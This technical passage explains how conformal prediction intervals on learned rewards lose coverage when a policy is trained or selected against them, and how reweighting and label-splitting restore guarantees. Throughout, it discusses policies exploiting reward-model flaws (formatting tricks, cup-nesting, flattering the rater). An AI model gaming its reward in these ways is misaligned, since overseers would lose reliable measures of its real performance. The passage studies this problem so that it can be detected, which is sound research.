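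| Test problems | Estimated distance | Bound | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Mixed competition math | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

The loss of more than 17 points came from new prompts, with the policy unchanged. The bounds are less secure than they look, because Fayyazi and colleagues estimated the distances from three features of the problems, such as how often the model solves them. Comparing a few features can miss differences between two distributions, so the true distances are probably larger. Another table in the paper lists a different target (84 percent) and coverage (83.8 percent) for GSM8K, so the exact losses are uncertain.

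The distance between the old and new distributions is hard to estimate for long responses or trajectories. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies this as the main practical obstacle. Any analysis of conformal prediction that corrects for a shift in advance needs some quantity relating the two distributions, and such quantities are difficult to evaluate in high dimensions.

Developers often track the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one, which is the log likelihood ratio between the two, averaged over the new policy's responses. Pinsker's inequality uses this to bound the total variation distance, d_TV ≤ √(KL/2). This bound guarantees a coverage loss below 5 percentage points only if the KL divergence is below 0.005. At a divergence of 2, the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees any coverage. Ackermann and colleagues plot results for language models whose KL divergence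 from the starting model reaches several tens.

Best-of-n has a better bound. The interval around the chosen response can miss only if at least one of the n intervals misses. If the model samples its responses independently, the chance that all n intervals contain their labels is at least (1 − α)ⁿ. At the 90 percent level, this guarantees 81 percent coverage for n = 2 and 66 percent for n = 4, but only 19 percent for n = 16. The bound still holds when some prompts are harder to judge than others, because misses that occur together make it more likely that all n intervals contain their labels.

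Some work on robots limits the change in the error instead of the change in probabilities. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) takes the threshold q from the current policy and adds a margin M for the effect of the next update. For rewards, an interval of ± (q + M) around the prediction keeps its coverage if the update raises the prediction error by at most M from any starting situation. This condition is plausible for a controller whose path shifts slightly with each update. It is less plausible for a language model that starts exploiting a flaw in its reward predictor, because the error on the same prompt could jump from 1 point to 6, and an interval that allowed for such jumps would span most of the reward scale.

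### When selecting on the score does harm

Optimization favors episodes with high predicted rewards, so it might seem that coverage must always fall. It doesn't have to. Suppose the true reward r and an error e are independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and the predictor outputs the raw score

p = r + e.

Assume also that the expert's label equals r. The prediction error p − r is then e, which is below 1.28 with probability 0.9. With a large calibration set, conformal prediction gives p − 1.28 as a lower bound on r, and this bound holds for 90 percent of episodes.

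In episodes with a score of p = 3, the reward and the error are usually both high. Each accounts for half of the score on average, because r and e have the same distribution. Given p, the reward is normal with mean p/2 and variance 1/2, so at p = 3 its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.71. The lower bound is 1.72, which is above the mean reward, and only 38 percent of these episodes reach it. At p = 0, the bound holds for more than 96 percent of episodes. The 90 percent coverage is an average over low scores, where the bound is lower than necessary, and high scores, where it is too high. Optimization selects high scores, so coverage falls.

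A developer can fix this by halving the score. The new predictor, p/2, is the mean of the reward r given p, and its error, p/2 − r, is normal with standard deviation 0.71 whatever the value of p. The calibrated lower bound becomes p/2 − 0.91, which is 0.59 at p = 3, and it holds for 90 percent of episodes at every score. The 90 percent bound therefore remains valid even for the highest-scoring episode out of a thousand.

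The learned reward must be right on average at each score, and the spread of its errors must not grow with the score. If high-scoring episodes are harder to judge, a bound with a constant margin will fail more often for them. When selection is among responses to the same prompt, as in best-of-n, the errors must have the same distribution at every score within each prompt.

Some forms of training come close to pure selection. A common objective is to maximize the predicted reward, or score, minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. Two responses to the same prompt with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the distribution of errors for a given prompt and score doesn't change.

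Real training only approximates this optimum. Each update changes parameters that affect many responses at once, so the policy can drift toward a feature for which the score is inaccurate. Suppose the policy in the example learns a formatting trick that raises e by 2 on average and leaves r unchanged. The corrected predictor p/2 was right for the old mixture of rewards and errors, but it now overestimates the reward by 1 on average, and its lower bound holds for only 45 percent of episodes.

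Coverage falls for two reasons. The score may be miscalibrated, so high scores overstate the reward even among the calibration policy's own episodes. Or the new policy may produce episodes where the learned regression is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues show that more labels from the old policy do not always prevent the second problem. If the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward everywhere, unlimited labels give it the best fit to the old policy's responses, which is generally not the best fit to the new policy's. They describe this failure as covariate shift combined with a misspecified model.

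### Measurements during optimization

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to systematically measure overoptimization. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models to imitate it, so they could score any response without paying for a label. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes, they found that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from the large model.

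Ackermann and colleagues tracked a reward model's accuracy in a toy task. An action is a point in a plane, the true reward has many peaks and valleys, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. They drew pairs of actions from the current policy and checked whether the reward model ranked them correctly. The reward model did well on the initial policy's actions, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward improved at first and then declined.

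Best-of-n sampling separates miscalibration from drift because the model that produces the responses never changes. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled n answers per problem from a small language model, with n up to 512, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and then fell to 71.5 percent at n = 512. On a set of hard reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. A larger n could not reduce accuracy if, within each problem, answers with higher scores were always at least as likely to be correct, so on some problems the highest-scoring answers must have been less likely to be correct than answers with lower scores.

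A better-calibrated reward can stay reliable during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on math problems. The reward was a larger model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. They calibrated this estimate once, on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, and then froze it. They checked all 25,600 answers that the policy produced in 100 training steps against an answer key that the reward never used.

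The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout. Across groups of answers with similar predictions, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.074. The gap was 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same large model, which took its probabilities from its next-word predictions. The policy improved from 72.2 to 76.8 percent on a separate test, so the optimization was fairly gentle. The result comes from a single run by the company that built the reward model.

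The same reward did worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on problems it had mostly failed before. The reward gave the policy's answers an average 28 percent probability of being correct, but only 17 percent were correct. It accepted 9 to 10 percent of wrong answers as correct throughout training, which suggests that the overconfidence came from the harder problems rather than from the policy learning to exploit the reward.

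Agnihotri and Kapoor also found that the reward model was overconfident on computer code. Before calibration, only 74 percent of the code answers it rated above 0.9 were correct, compared with 87 percent for math. They attribute this to the model scoring code without running it, which means it can't detect that a hidden test will fail.

None of these studies measured the coverage of reward intervals while a policy was training. Pan and colleagues tested their intervals only on fixed datasets, and they concede that severe shift during optimization may make the intervals less reliable.

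## Can reweighting the labeled episodes restore coverage?

In the example with two kinds of episodes, the calibration policy exploited the predictor's flaw in 5 percent of its episodes, and the new policy does so in half of them. The calibration set usually contains a few exploiting episodes, which give some information about the errors the new policy will cause, but they are underrepresented. Weighted conformal prediction corrects the proportions by weighting each calibration episode x in proportion to its likelihood ratio w(x), the probability of x under the new policy divided by its probability under the calibration policy. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and proved that it restores the coverage guarantee if the ratios are exact.

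### The weighted quantile

Imagine a shuffled pile that contains the 50 calibration episodes and the new one, all with their labels, and suppose we have to guess which episode is new. If one policy produced them all, each is the new one with probability 1/51. After a policy change, an episode that the new policy favors is a better guess. The probability that episode i came from the new policy and the other 50 from the calibration policy is proportional to

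P_new(xᵢ) × (the product of P_cal(xⱼ) over the other 50 episodes).

The labels contribute the same factors whichever episode is new, because under covariate shift the distribution of the label for a given episode stays the same. Dividing by the product of all 51 calibration probabilities leaves w(xᵢ), so the probability that episode i is the new one is

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x₅₁)).

The new error S₅₁ is therefore the i-th of the 51 errors with probability pᵢ. To find the weighted quantile, we sort the errors from smallest to largest and add up their probabilities in that order until the total reaches 1 − α. The last error added is the weighted quantile, and S₅₁ is no larger than it with probability at least 1 − α.

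In practice S₅₁ is unknown because the new episode has no label, so the method puts its probability p₅₁ at infinity. This doesn't reduce coverage. If S₅₁ is above the weighted quantile, moving it to infinity doesn't change the quantile, and the interval misses the label either way. If S₅₁ is at or below the quantile, the move can't lower the quantile, so the interval still contains the label. The interval is again prediction ± q, with q now the weighted quantile. When all ratios equal 1, each error has probability 1/51 and q is the 46th smallest error, as before.

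We only need to know the ratios up to a common constant factor, because that factor cancels in pᵢ.

The argument requires independent episodes and a new policy that the developer fixed without using the calibration labels. It also requires overlap, meaning that the calibration policy could have produced every episode the new policy can produce. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the method depends on covariate shift and on exact or nearly exact ratios.

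### The two kinds of episodes again

Exploiting episodes have a ratio of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and ordinary ones have a ratio of 0.50/0.95 ≈ 0.526. If the calibration set contains 47 ordinary episodes and 3 exploiting ones, their ratios add up to 47 × 0.526 + 3 × 10 ≈ 54.7.

If the new episode is an exploiting one, its ratio of 10 brings the total to 64.7, and the method puts 10/64.7, or about 15 percent, of the probability at infinity. The calibration errors together hold less than 85 percent, so the cumulative probability doesn't reach 90 percent at any finite error. The interval is therefore unbounded and covers the whole reward scale.

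An ordinary new episode puts about 1 percent of the probability at infinity. Each exploiting calibration episode has 18 percent, and each ordinary one has about 1 percent. The cumulative probability passes 90 percent only at the largest of the three exploiting errors, unless ten or more ordinary errors are even larger. The developer gets a finite interval for this episode, but errors from exploiting episodes determine its width. If the exploiting errors are 4, 5 and 6 points and the ordinary ones are mostly below 1.5, the interval is ±6 points.

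Both results look too conservative. The interval always covers exploiting episodes, and it covers ordinary ones at least as often as the old interval did, so coverage under the new policy is at least 97 percent instead of 90. Ordinary conformal prediction can't exceed its target by this much, because each error has a probability of only 1/51. With unequal weights, a single error can have a probability of 18 percent, and Tibshirani and colleagues see no useful upper limit on coverage without further conditions on the weights.

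The unbounded interval is still a reasonable answer. Three labels from exploiting episodes are too few on their own for a finite 90 percent interval, which takes at least nine. In the weighted method, the interval for a new episode with ratio w is finite only if the calibration ratios add up to at least 9w. The average ratio under the calibration policy is 1, so this takes about 9w labels, or 90 in this example.

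### An experiment with airfoils

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise from a NASA dataset. A linear regression predicted the noise from five features, such as frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 trials, they used a quarter of the data to fit the regression, a quarter for calibration and half for testing. They then created a shifted test set by sampling points from the first one with probability proportional to the exponential of the difference between two features, so they knew the true likelihood ratio up to a constant.

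At a target of 90 percent, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2 percent of the original test points but only 82.2 percent of the shifted ones. Weighting with the true ratios raised coverage on the shifted points to 90.8 percent. Coverage varied more from trial to trial than it had without a shift, because the weights reduce the effective sample size.

Tibshirani and colleagues also estimated the ratios by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones, which needs no labels. If the classifier gives input x a probability p(x) of being new, the odds p(x)/(1 − p(x)) are proportional to the likelihood ratio. Coverage was 91.0 percent with both logistic regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees). This was an easy case for logistic regression, which assumes that the log ratio is a linear function of the features, because the true log ratio was linear.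 The random forest sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which implies an infinite ratio, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Some of its intervals were much longer than those from logistic regression.

*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) repeats the design with a different method, MVP. MVP's coverage was more tightly concentrated around 90 percent than that of weighted conformal prediction with the true ratios, and its intervals were about as wide. The true ratios guarantee average coverage, but they don't make weighted conformal prediction the most stable method.

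Five numerical features are far simpler than a thousand-word response or a video of a robot arm. A classifier that compares responses from two language models can easily miss a difference that matters to the rater. To reweight for a policy change, though, the developer often doesn't need a classifier.

### Ratios that a developer can calculate

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it calculates a probability for each possible next token. If both policies get prompts from the same pool, the likelihood ratio of a response is the product of the token ratios. It is easier to work with logarithms:

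log w = log π_new(response | prompt) − log π_cal(response | prompt),

where each term is a sum over the tokens. If a response has a log probability of −180 under the new model and −184 under the old one, its ratio is e⁴ ≈ 55. A developer who has kept both models can calculate this by running each of them over the response once.

The probabilities must be the ones used in sampling, after applying any temperature setting (which makes the choice of tokens more or less random) and any rule that discards unlikely tokens. If the old policy discarded a token that the new policy can produce, some new responses had zero probability under the old policy. Their ratio is infinite, and no weighting can restore the guarantee for them.

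Even exact ratios may be useless after extensive training. At a KL divergence of 30, which Ackermann and colleagues' language models reached, a typical new response has a ratio of about e³⁰, or ten trillion, while the calibration responses' ratios have an expected value of 1. The new response therefore receives almost all the probability, which the method places at infinity, so the interval is unbounded.

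For the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β, the ratio is

w = e^(score/β) / Z(prompt),

where the score is the predicted reward and Z is the average of e^(score/β) over the starting policy's responses to that prompt. Z doesn't cancel across calibration episodes, because it differs from prompt to prompt. A developer can estimate it without expert labels by sampling extra responses from the starting policy and scoring them with the reward predictor. With β = 2, a response that scores 9 has e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times the ratio of one that scores 6 for the same prompt. Token probabilities are safer if the developer has them, because a trained policy won't match this formula exactly.

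For best-of-n, let u be the share of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower than the given response. The response wins if one of the n draws produces it and the other n − 1 draws score lower. Ignoring ties, this gives

w = n × uⁿ⁻¹.

The ratio can't exceed n, with or without ties. The table shows how it depends on a response's rank.

| Share of responses that score lower | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
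|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.0005 | about 0 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 13.8 | 34 |
| Nearly 100% | 4 | 16 | 64 |

Weighting works better for best-of-n than for most training because the ratios have an upper limit. For n = 16, the earlier bound guaranteed only 19 percent coverage for a 90 percent interval. Weighting restores 90 percent coverage, and with about 9n = 144 labels, even the highest-scoring response usually gets a finite interval. The developer must estimate u from extra responses to each prompt, but the predictor can score these responses.

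Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if a policy change directly alters only one choice, weighting requires only the ratio for that choice. Suppose a developer changes how often the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) asks for bullet points, from 20 percent of conversations to 40, and the model answers each version of the prompt as before. A conversation whose prompt asks for bullet points then has a ratio of 2, and any other has a ratio of 0.75, no matter how long the response is. The same is true of the two-kinds example, where the new policy changed only how often each kind occurs. Reinforcement learning rarely produces such a simple change, since it can alter every token probability.

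### Predicting the reward before the policy acts

The weights can depend on information that the predictor doesn't have. The cup-stacking predictor received only an overhead image, in which nested cups look like stacked ones. A developer who has logged the robot's actions can still calculate each episode's ratio from the complete record. The calibration episodes in which the robot nested the cups get large weights, and the coverage proof still holds, as long as the calibration policy sometimes nested cups.

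This requires a finished episode. A developer may instead want to predict how well the new policy will do on a given prompt before it writes anything. The only input is then the prompt, or context, and the distribution of the reward given the context depends on the policy, so the shift is no longer covariate shift. Taufiq and colleagues study this problem, which they call conformal off-policy prediction.

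Suppose a model can give a short or a long answer to a certain prompt. The expert approves of 90 percent of short answers and 30 percent of long ones. The calibration policy gives a short answer 20 percent of the time, so the expert approves 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42 percent of its answers. The new policy gives a short answer 70 percent of the time and wins approval for 72 percent. The likelihood ratio of the context x and the label y together is therefore

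w(x, approved) = 0.72/0.42 ≈ 1.71 and w(x, not approved) = 0.28/0.58 ≈ 0.48.

The action ratios are 3.5 for a short answer and 0.375 for a long one. These weights are closer to 1 because w(x, y) is the average action ratio among calibration episodes with that context and label, and averaging evens out the extremes.

The weight depends on the label, so the probability at infinity for a new prompt varies with the candidate label. Taufiq and colleagues therefore calculate the weights and the weighted quantile for each label in a grid, and keep the label if its nonconformity score is no larger than that quantile. To get the weights, they model how the label depends on the context and the action, then average that model over actions from each policy.

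Reweighting was tested in a simulation with four actions, 5,000 calibration episodes and a target coverage of 90 percent. The table compares the methods when the policy stays the same and under the largest shift tested.

| Intervals | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, largest shift | Length, no shift | Length, largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 90% | 85% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Weighted, true ratios | 90% | 90% | 8.9 | 9.6 |
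| Weighted, estimated ratios | 90% | 91% | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Label model without calibration | 90% | 87% | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Separate intervals for each action, combined | 96% | 96% | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| Reweighted labels, same interval for every context | 89% | 94% | 24.1 | 43.1 |

Reweighting with the true ratios restored coverage and lengthened the intervals by only about 8 percent. The shift was mild, however, and 5,000 labels are far more than an expert is likely to provide for robot episodes.

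On a dataset of website recommendations, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction rose from 91 to 96 percent as the policy changed, while the coverage of weighted intervals stayed between 89 and 91 percent. The new policies chose the website with the highest predicted relevance less often than the old policy did. Training on predicted rewards tends to make a policy choose the highest-scoring option more often, so the overcoverage here is no reason to expect unweighted intervals to be safe after such training.

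The method depends on its label model. Wan, Li and Wu (2025) avoid that model in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* by rejection sampling. The developer keeps each old episode with probability w/B, where w is the episode's action ratio and B is the largest possible ratio. The kept pairs of contexts and rewards have the same distribution as pairs from the new policy, so the developer can apply a conformal procedure to them without weights.

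PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and refers to the stricter guarantee described earlier, which holds for all but a small fraction of calibration sets. Achieving 90 percent coverage in 90 percent of calibration sets requires at least 22 surviving episodes.

Rejection sampling keeps only one labeled episode in B on average. In the two-kinds example, where B is 10, it keeps all 3 exploiting episodes but only two or three of the 47 ordinary ones. These five or six episodes are too few for any finite 90 percent interval, whereas weighting gave finite intervals for ordinary episodes.

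Wan and colleagues compared the approaches in a simulation with 2,000 episodes, half of them for calibration, and a coverage target of 80 percent. The true rewards followed a mixture of two normal distributions, but the label model in Taufiq and colleagues' method assumed a single normal distribution. That method generally missed the target, while the versions with rejection sampling reached it in most runs. The PAC intervals widened only moderately as the required confidence rose.

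### Ratios multiply over long episodes

The likelihood ratio for a whole episode is the product of the action ratios at each step, so small changes compound quickly. If every action in a 50-step episode is 1.1 times as likely under the new policy, the episode's ratio is 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117, and if every action is 0.9 times as likely, it is about 0.005. Over 200 steps, a ratio of 1.1 per step gives about 190 million.

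*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2023) selects matching episodes. It can't simply keep the episodes where the old policy's action matches one drawn from the new policy for the same context, because those episodes don't in general have the new policy's mix of actions. In the example with short and long answers, the match rates would be 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for short answers and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for long ones, so 37 percent of the kept episodes would have short answers, while the new policy gives short answers 70 percent of the time.

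Zhang and colleagues instead draw the action from an auxiliary policy whose probabilities are proportional to the ratio π_new/π_cal. For the two answers these ratios are 3.5 and 0.375, so the auxiliary probabilities are about 90 and 10 percent. The match rates become 0.2 × 0.90 ≈ 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.10 ≈ 0.08, and 70 percent of the kept episodes have short answers, as under the new policy. The share of episodes kept varies between contexts, and weighted conformal prediction corrects for that. If the developer knows the old policy exactly, the method guarantees coverage at any sample size without a model of the label.

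The selection works only for a finite set of actions, and the sample shrinks with every decision. In this example, 26 percent of episodes remain after one decision, but only about one in 900 remains after five decisions with the same probabilities. Zhang and colleagues reduce this loss by weighting all the episodes according to their chance of selection, or by repeating the selection many times and combining the intervals. They tested horizons of up to five decisions and concede that the method would be inefficient for long ones.

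The method was also tested on records from a short-video app, where the policy decided which users would see a pop-up recommending the search function. The records came from an experiment, so the old policy was known. With a target of 90 percent, four versions of the method covered between 89.6 and 91.0 percent of users' later search frequencies. In the simulations with two decisions, the versions that reused more of the data did much better than the one that selected episodes only once, because a single selection left too few episodes.

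In *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023) used longer episodes, of 20 and 40 steps, in which a policy manages a store's stock under random demand. They weighted each episode by the average ratio among training episodes with the same starting stock and total reward. As with the two answers, this average is less extreme than the ratios of single episodes, but it still has to be estimated from them. The old policy acted at random 40 percent of the time and otherwise took the action that was best in the long run. When the new policy acts at random 65 percent of the time, the largest ratio per step is 0.65/0.40 = 1.625, which allows ratios of up to 270 million over 40 steps.

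Foffano and colleagues also tried to train a neural network to predict the weights. When the two policies differ a lot, almost all ratios over a long horizon are close to zero and a few are very large, so a network tends to learn to output zero. They used the averages in their experiments instead.

Foffano and colleagues also address interval length. The usual score for quantile regression extends the interval equally at both ends, so the interval stays centered on the old policy's rewards. If the new policy earns 20 points more, the interval must extend 20 points higher, which also extends it 20 points lower unnecessarily. Their method calibrates each end separately at half the allowed miss rate α, so the interval can shift. The coverage guarantee still holds because the two miss rates add up to at most α.

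In tests with a 90 percent target, the symmetric intervals kept their coverage over 20 steps but became long when the policies differed. Intervals whose two ends were set separately were shorter and had better coverage. A comparison method that estimated the quantiles by importance sampling, without conformal calibration, lost coverage as the new policy moved away from the old one. Over 40 steps, that method reached the target only when the policies were nearly the same.

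Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) avoid whole-episode ratios in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*. Their target is the total reward over an endless future, discounted so that later rewards count for less. They add up the observed rewards over a few steps and sample the remainder from a model of future rewards. The nonconformity score is the prediction's error against this partly simulated total. To correct for the new policy, they resample short stretches of the old episodes with estimated weights.

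Using short stretches keeps the weights manageable but weakens the guarantee, which holds only for large samples and depends on the accuracy of both the weights and the simulated remainder. Gan and colleagues report better coverage than uncalibrated quantiles in a synthetic task and in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The method also needs a reward at each step, which is a drawback for expert labels because a single score for a whole cup-stacking attempt can't be divided into short stretches.

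### When the weights are wrong

Estimated weights cost coverage, and Lei and Candès found a limit on the loss in 2021. Taufiq and colleagues extended their result to weights that involve the label. If ŵ is the estimated ratio, scaled so that its average under the calibration policy is 1, coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ, where

Δ = ½ × (the average of |ŵ − w| under the calibration policy).

Foffano and colleagues prove this by treating the incorrect weights as the correct ones for a slightly different policy, under which coverage is at least 1 − α. Coverage under that policy and the real one can differ by at most Δ, the total variation distance between them.

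Suppose the developer believes the new policy exploits the flaw in 30 percent of its episodes, when the true share is 50 percent. The estimated weights are 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74 for episodes without the exploit and 0.30/0.05 = 6 for episodes with it, instead of the correct 0.53 and 10. This gives Δ = 0.20, so guaranteed coverage drops from 90 to 70 percent. Leaving the episodes unweighted gives Δ = 0.45, the same loss as in the earlier bound.

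Developers often cap large ratios to keep a few episodes from dominating, but the same formula shows that this weakens the guarantee. With a cap of 4 in the two-kinds example, a new exploiting episode puts only 9.8 percent of the weight at infinity, so it gets a finite 90 percent interval. But the capped weights are right for a policy that exploits the flaw in 29 percent of its episodes, which is less often than the new policy does, so the guarantee falls to about 69 percent.

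Lei and Candès showed that, in large samples, quantile regression with weighted calibration approaches its target coverage if either the ratios used as weights or the estimated quantiles are accurate, a property called double robustness. Accurate quantiles can compensate for inaccurate weights because exact quantiles give the right coverage whatever the mix of episodes, so calibration has almost nothing to correct. Taufiq and colleagues note that their method lacks this property. When only the context is known, the quantiles depend on the new policy, and learning them from old data requires accurate ratios.

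We can also combine weights with a second model and the unlabeled episodes from the new policy, which are usually plentiful. Let g(x, q) be a model's estimate of the probability that the prediction error for episode x is at most q. To estimate coverage at a given q,

1. average g(x, q) over the unlabeled new episodes;
2. for each calibration episode, take 1 if its error is at most q and 0 otherwise, and subtract g(x, q);
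3. add the average of these differences, weighted by ŵ, to the result of step 1.

The developer then uses the smallest q for which the estimated coverage reaches 90 percent. If G(x, q) is the true probability, the estimate is off by the average of (ŵ − w)(G − g) under the calibration policy. This multiplies the error in the weights by the error in the model, so the estimate is right if either the weights or the model is right.

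In the two-kinds example, the unweighted interval covered 14 percent of exploiting episodes and 54 percent of all the new policy's episodes. Suppose the developer again estimates a 30 percent share of exploiting episodes, and the model g predicts 24 percent coverage for them instead of 14. The wrong weights alone would give an estimate of 70 percent, and the wrong model alone would give 59 percent. The combined estimate is 56 percent, which is closer to the actual 54 percent. Unlike the guarantee with exact weights, the guarantee for the combined method is only approximate in small samples, because the estimate doesn't account for the new episode's unknown score. The method also helps least when the weights and the model both have large errors on the same episodes, which is likely for exploiting episodes because the calibration set has so few of them.

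### Covering a whole class of shifts

The method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* doesn't require the developer to know the likelihood ratio. The developer chooses a few features of an episode, and the intervals keep their coverage for every new policy whose ratio is a weighted sum of those features, including policies that don't exist yet.

Instead of a single q for all episodes, the method uses a threshold that depends on the features:

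q(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_dφ_d(x),

where φ₁ to φ_d are the features. It fits the coefficients θ by quantile regression on the calibration errors, together with a possible error for the new episode. The new label's interval contains each value whose error is no larger than the fitted threshold. At the best fit, the misses balance out for each feature. In other words, the share of errors above the threshold is about α even when we count each episode in proportion to φⱼ(x). If this holds for each feature, it also holds for any weighted sum of them, and a likelihood ratio of that form is just another way of counting the episodes.

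For best-of-n, the ratio is n × uⁿ⁻¹. One calibration with the features 1, u, u² and u³ therefore covers best-of-1, 2, 3 and 4 and any mixture of them, so the developer can choose among them after calibrating.

With one feature for ordinary episodes and another for exploiting ones, the method amounts to calibrating each kind separately. The intervals then have 90 percent coverage whatever share of the new policy's episodes exploit the flaw. Ordinary episodes get narrow intervals again, because errors on exploiting episodes no longer affect their threshold. Exploiting episodes still get an unbounded interval, because only three are labeled and a bounded interval requires at least nine.

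Each additional feature requires more calibration data, so a developer with 50 labels can use only a few. Those features also have to describe what the new policy will change. If the developer chooses length and formatting but the policy learns to flatter the rater, the likelihood ratio falls outside the class and the guarantee no longer applies.

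## What if the new policy was trained or chosen with the calibration labels?

The proof behind weighted conformal prediction assumes that the developer fixed the new policy without using the calibration labels. Developers with few labels are tempted to break this condition by using the same labels to train the reward predictor, choose among candidate policies and calibrate the intervals. The new episode then depends on the calibration set, so coverage can fall below the target level even if every likelihood ratio is exact.

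Suppose a language model answers equally often in each of ten styles, such as a bulleted list or a short story. An expert labels nine responses in each style. The reward predictor's errors have the same distribution in every style, though the developer doesn't know this. For a policy that always answers in one style, responses in that style have a ratio of 10 and all others have a ratio of 0. The weighted 90 percent interval is then the prediction plus or minus the largest of that style's nine errors. If the developer picks the style in advance, coverage is 9/10.

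The developer instead calculates the interval for every style and trains the policy to use the style with the narrowest one. The errors in that style are small partly by luck. For each style, the probability that a fresh error is at most q behaves like the largest of nine uniform draws, and the developer's choice picks the smallest of ten such values. Its average is

9/10 × 18/19 × 27/28 × … × 90/91 ≈ 0.73.

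Coverage drops from 90 to 73 percent, although the weights are exact and each interval was valid for a style chosen in advance.

Less obvious uses of the labels have the same effect. A developer might stop training when the intervals become too wide, or try several KL penalties and keep the one whose intervals look best. Using the lower ends of the intervals as the training reward does too, if the intervals' width varies between episodes. If the half-width is q·u(x), for example, q is computed from the calibration labels, and a larger q pushes the policy further from uncertain episodes.

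### Keeping the calibration labels apart

The simplest remedy is to split the labels, as Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) explain in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. One part trains the predictor and, through it, the policy, while the other is used only for calibration. Given the training labels, the new policy is fixed and the calibration episodes are independent of it. The problem is again ordinary covariate shift, so the usual weights restore the guarantee.

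One calibration set can be used for many policies, as long as none of them depends on it. If a developer saves ten versions of the policy during training and calculates intervals for all ten, each version's intervals have 90 percent coverage. But if the developer then resumes training from the version with the best intervals, the next policy depends on the calibration labels.

Repeated rounds of training therefore use up the labels. Suppose a developer has 50 calibration labels and plans five rounds, each guided by the intervals from the round before. Splitting the labels evenly gives each round ten. A finite 90 percent interval needs at least nine labels without any shift, and about 27 for an episode with a likelihood ratio of 3.

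### Swapping the new episode with a labeled one

Fannjiang and colleagues also show how to use every label for both training and calibration. Their method applies to what they call feedback covariate shift, which has three steps.

1. The calibration policy produces episodes independently, and an expert labels them.
2. The developer derives a new policy from these labeled episodes.
3. The new policy produces an episode. The distribution of its label, given the episode, is the same as before.

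The procedure in step 2 can be arbitrarily complicated, and a tiny change in the labels may lead to a completely different policy. The only requirement is that the order of the labeled episodes doesn't matter.

The weights again come from guessing which of the 51 episodes in a shuffled pile is the new one. With a fixed new policy, we only had to ask how likely that policy was to produce each episode. Now each guess implies a different policy, because if episode i is the new one, the developer must have trained on the other 50. The weight of episode i is therefore proportional to

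vᵢ = P(xᵢ under the policy trained on the other 50 episodes) / P_cal(xᵢ).

For the episode that is actually new, this is the policy the developer has. To find it for a calibration episode, we swap that episode with the new one and work out which policy the developer would have trained.

The swap puts the new episode's unknown label into the training data, so we have to repeat the calculation for each candidate label. For each candidate, we compute 51 errors, each from a predictor trained on the other 50 episodes. We keep the candidate if the new episode's error is no larger than the weighted quantile of all 51 errors. Fannjiang and colleagues prove that the resulting set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Their result holds for any number of labels, as long as the calibration policy could have produced every episode that any of these policies can produce.

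The example with ten styles shows what the swap does. The predictor is fixed, and only the choice of style depends on the calibration labels. Suppose the largest error is 1.2 in the chosen style and 1.5 in the runner-up. We only need to consider swaps within the chosen style, because the expert labels exactly nine responses in each style.

- **A candidate label with an error of 1.3.** If the new response had been one of the nine, the style's largest error would have been 1.3, and the developer would still have chosen this style. All ten responses get equal weight. The new error is the largest of the ten, so we reject the label.
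- **A candidate label with an error of 3.** If the new response had been one of the nine, the developer would have chosen another style, and the policy would never have produced a response in this one. All nine swaps get zero weight, so the new response has all the weight and we keep the label.

The set thus contains every label within 1.2 points of the prediction and every label more than 1.5 points away. It includes the distant labels because the developer chose the style for its small calibration errors, which therefore provide little evidence about whether large errors occur. On average, such sets contain the label about 92 percent of the time, but they exclude very few possible labels.

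The method also requires many training runs. With 50 labels and 11 possible scores, it takes about 51 × 11 = 561. Fannjiang and colleagues reduce this to 51 for ridge regression and Gaussian process regression, two methods whose predictions are a linear function of the candidate label. Even 51 runs are too many if each one trains a language model with reinforcement learning.

### Coverage and width in protein design

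Protein design resembles training on predicted rewards. An engineer measures a property such as brightness in some proteins, fits a model to the measurements, and uses it to propose proteins that should score higher.

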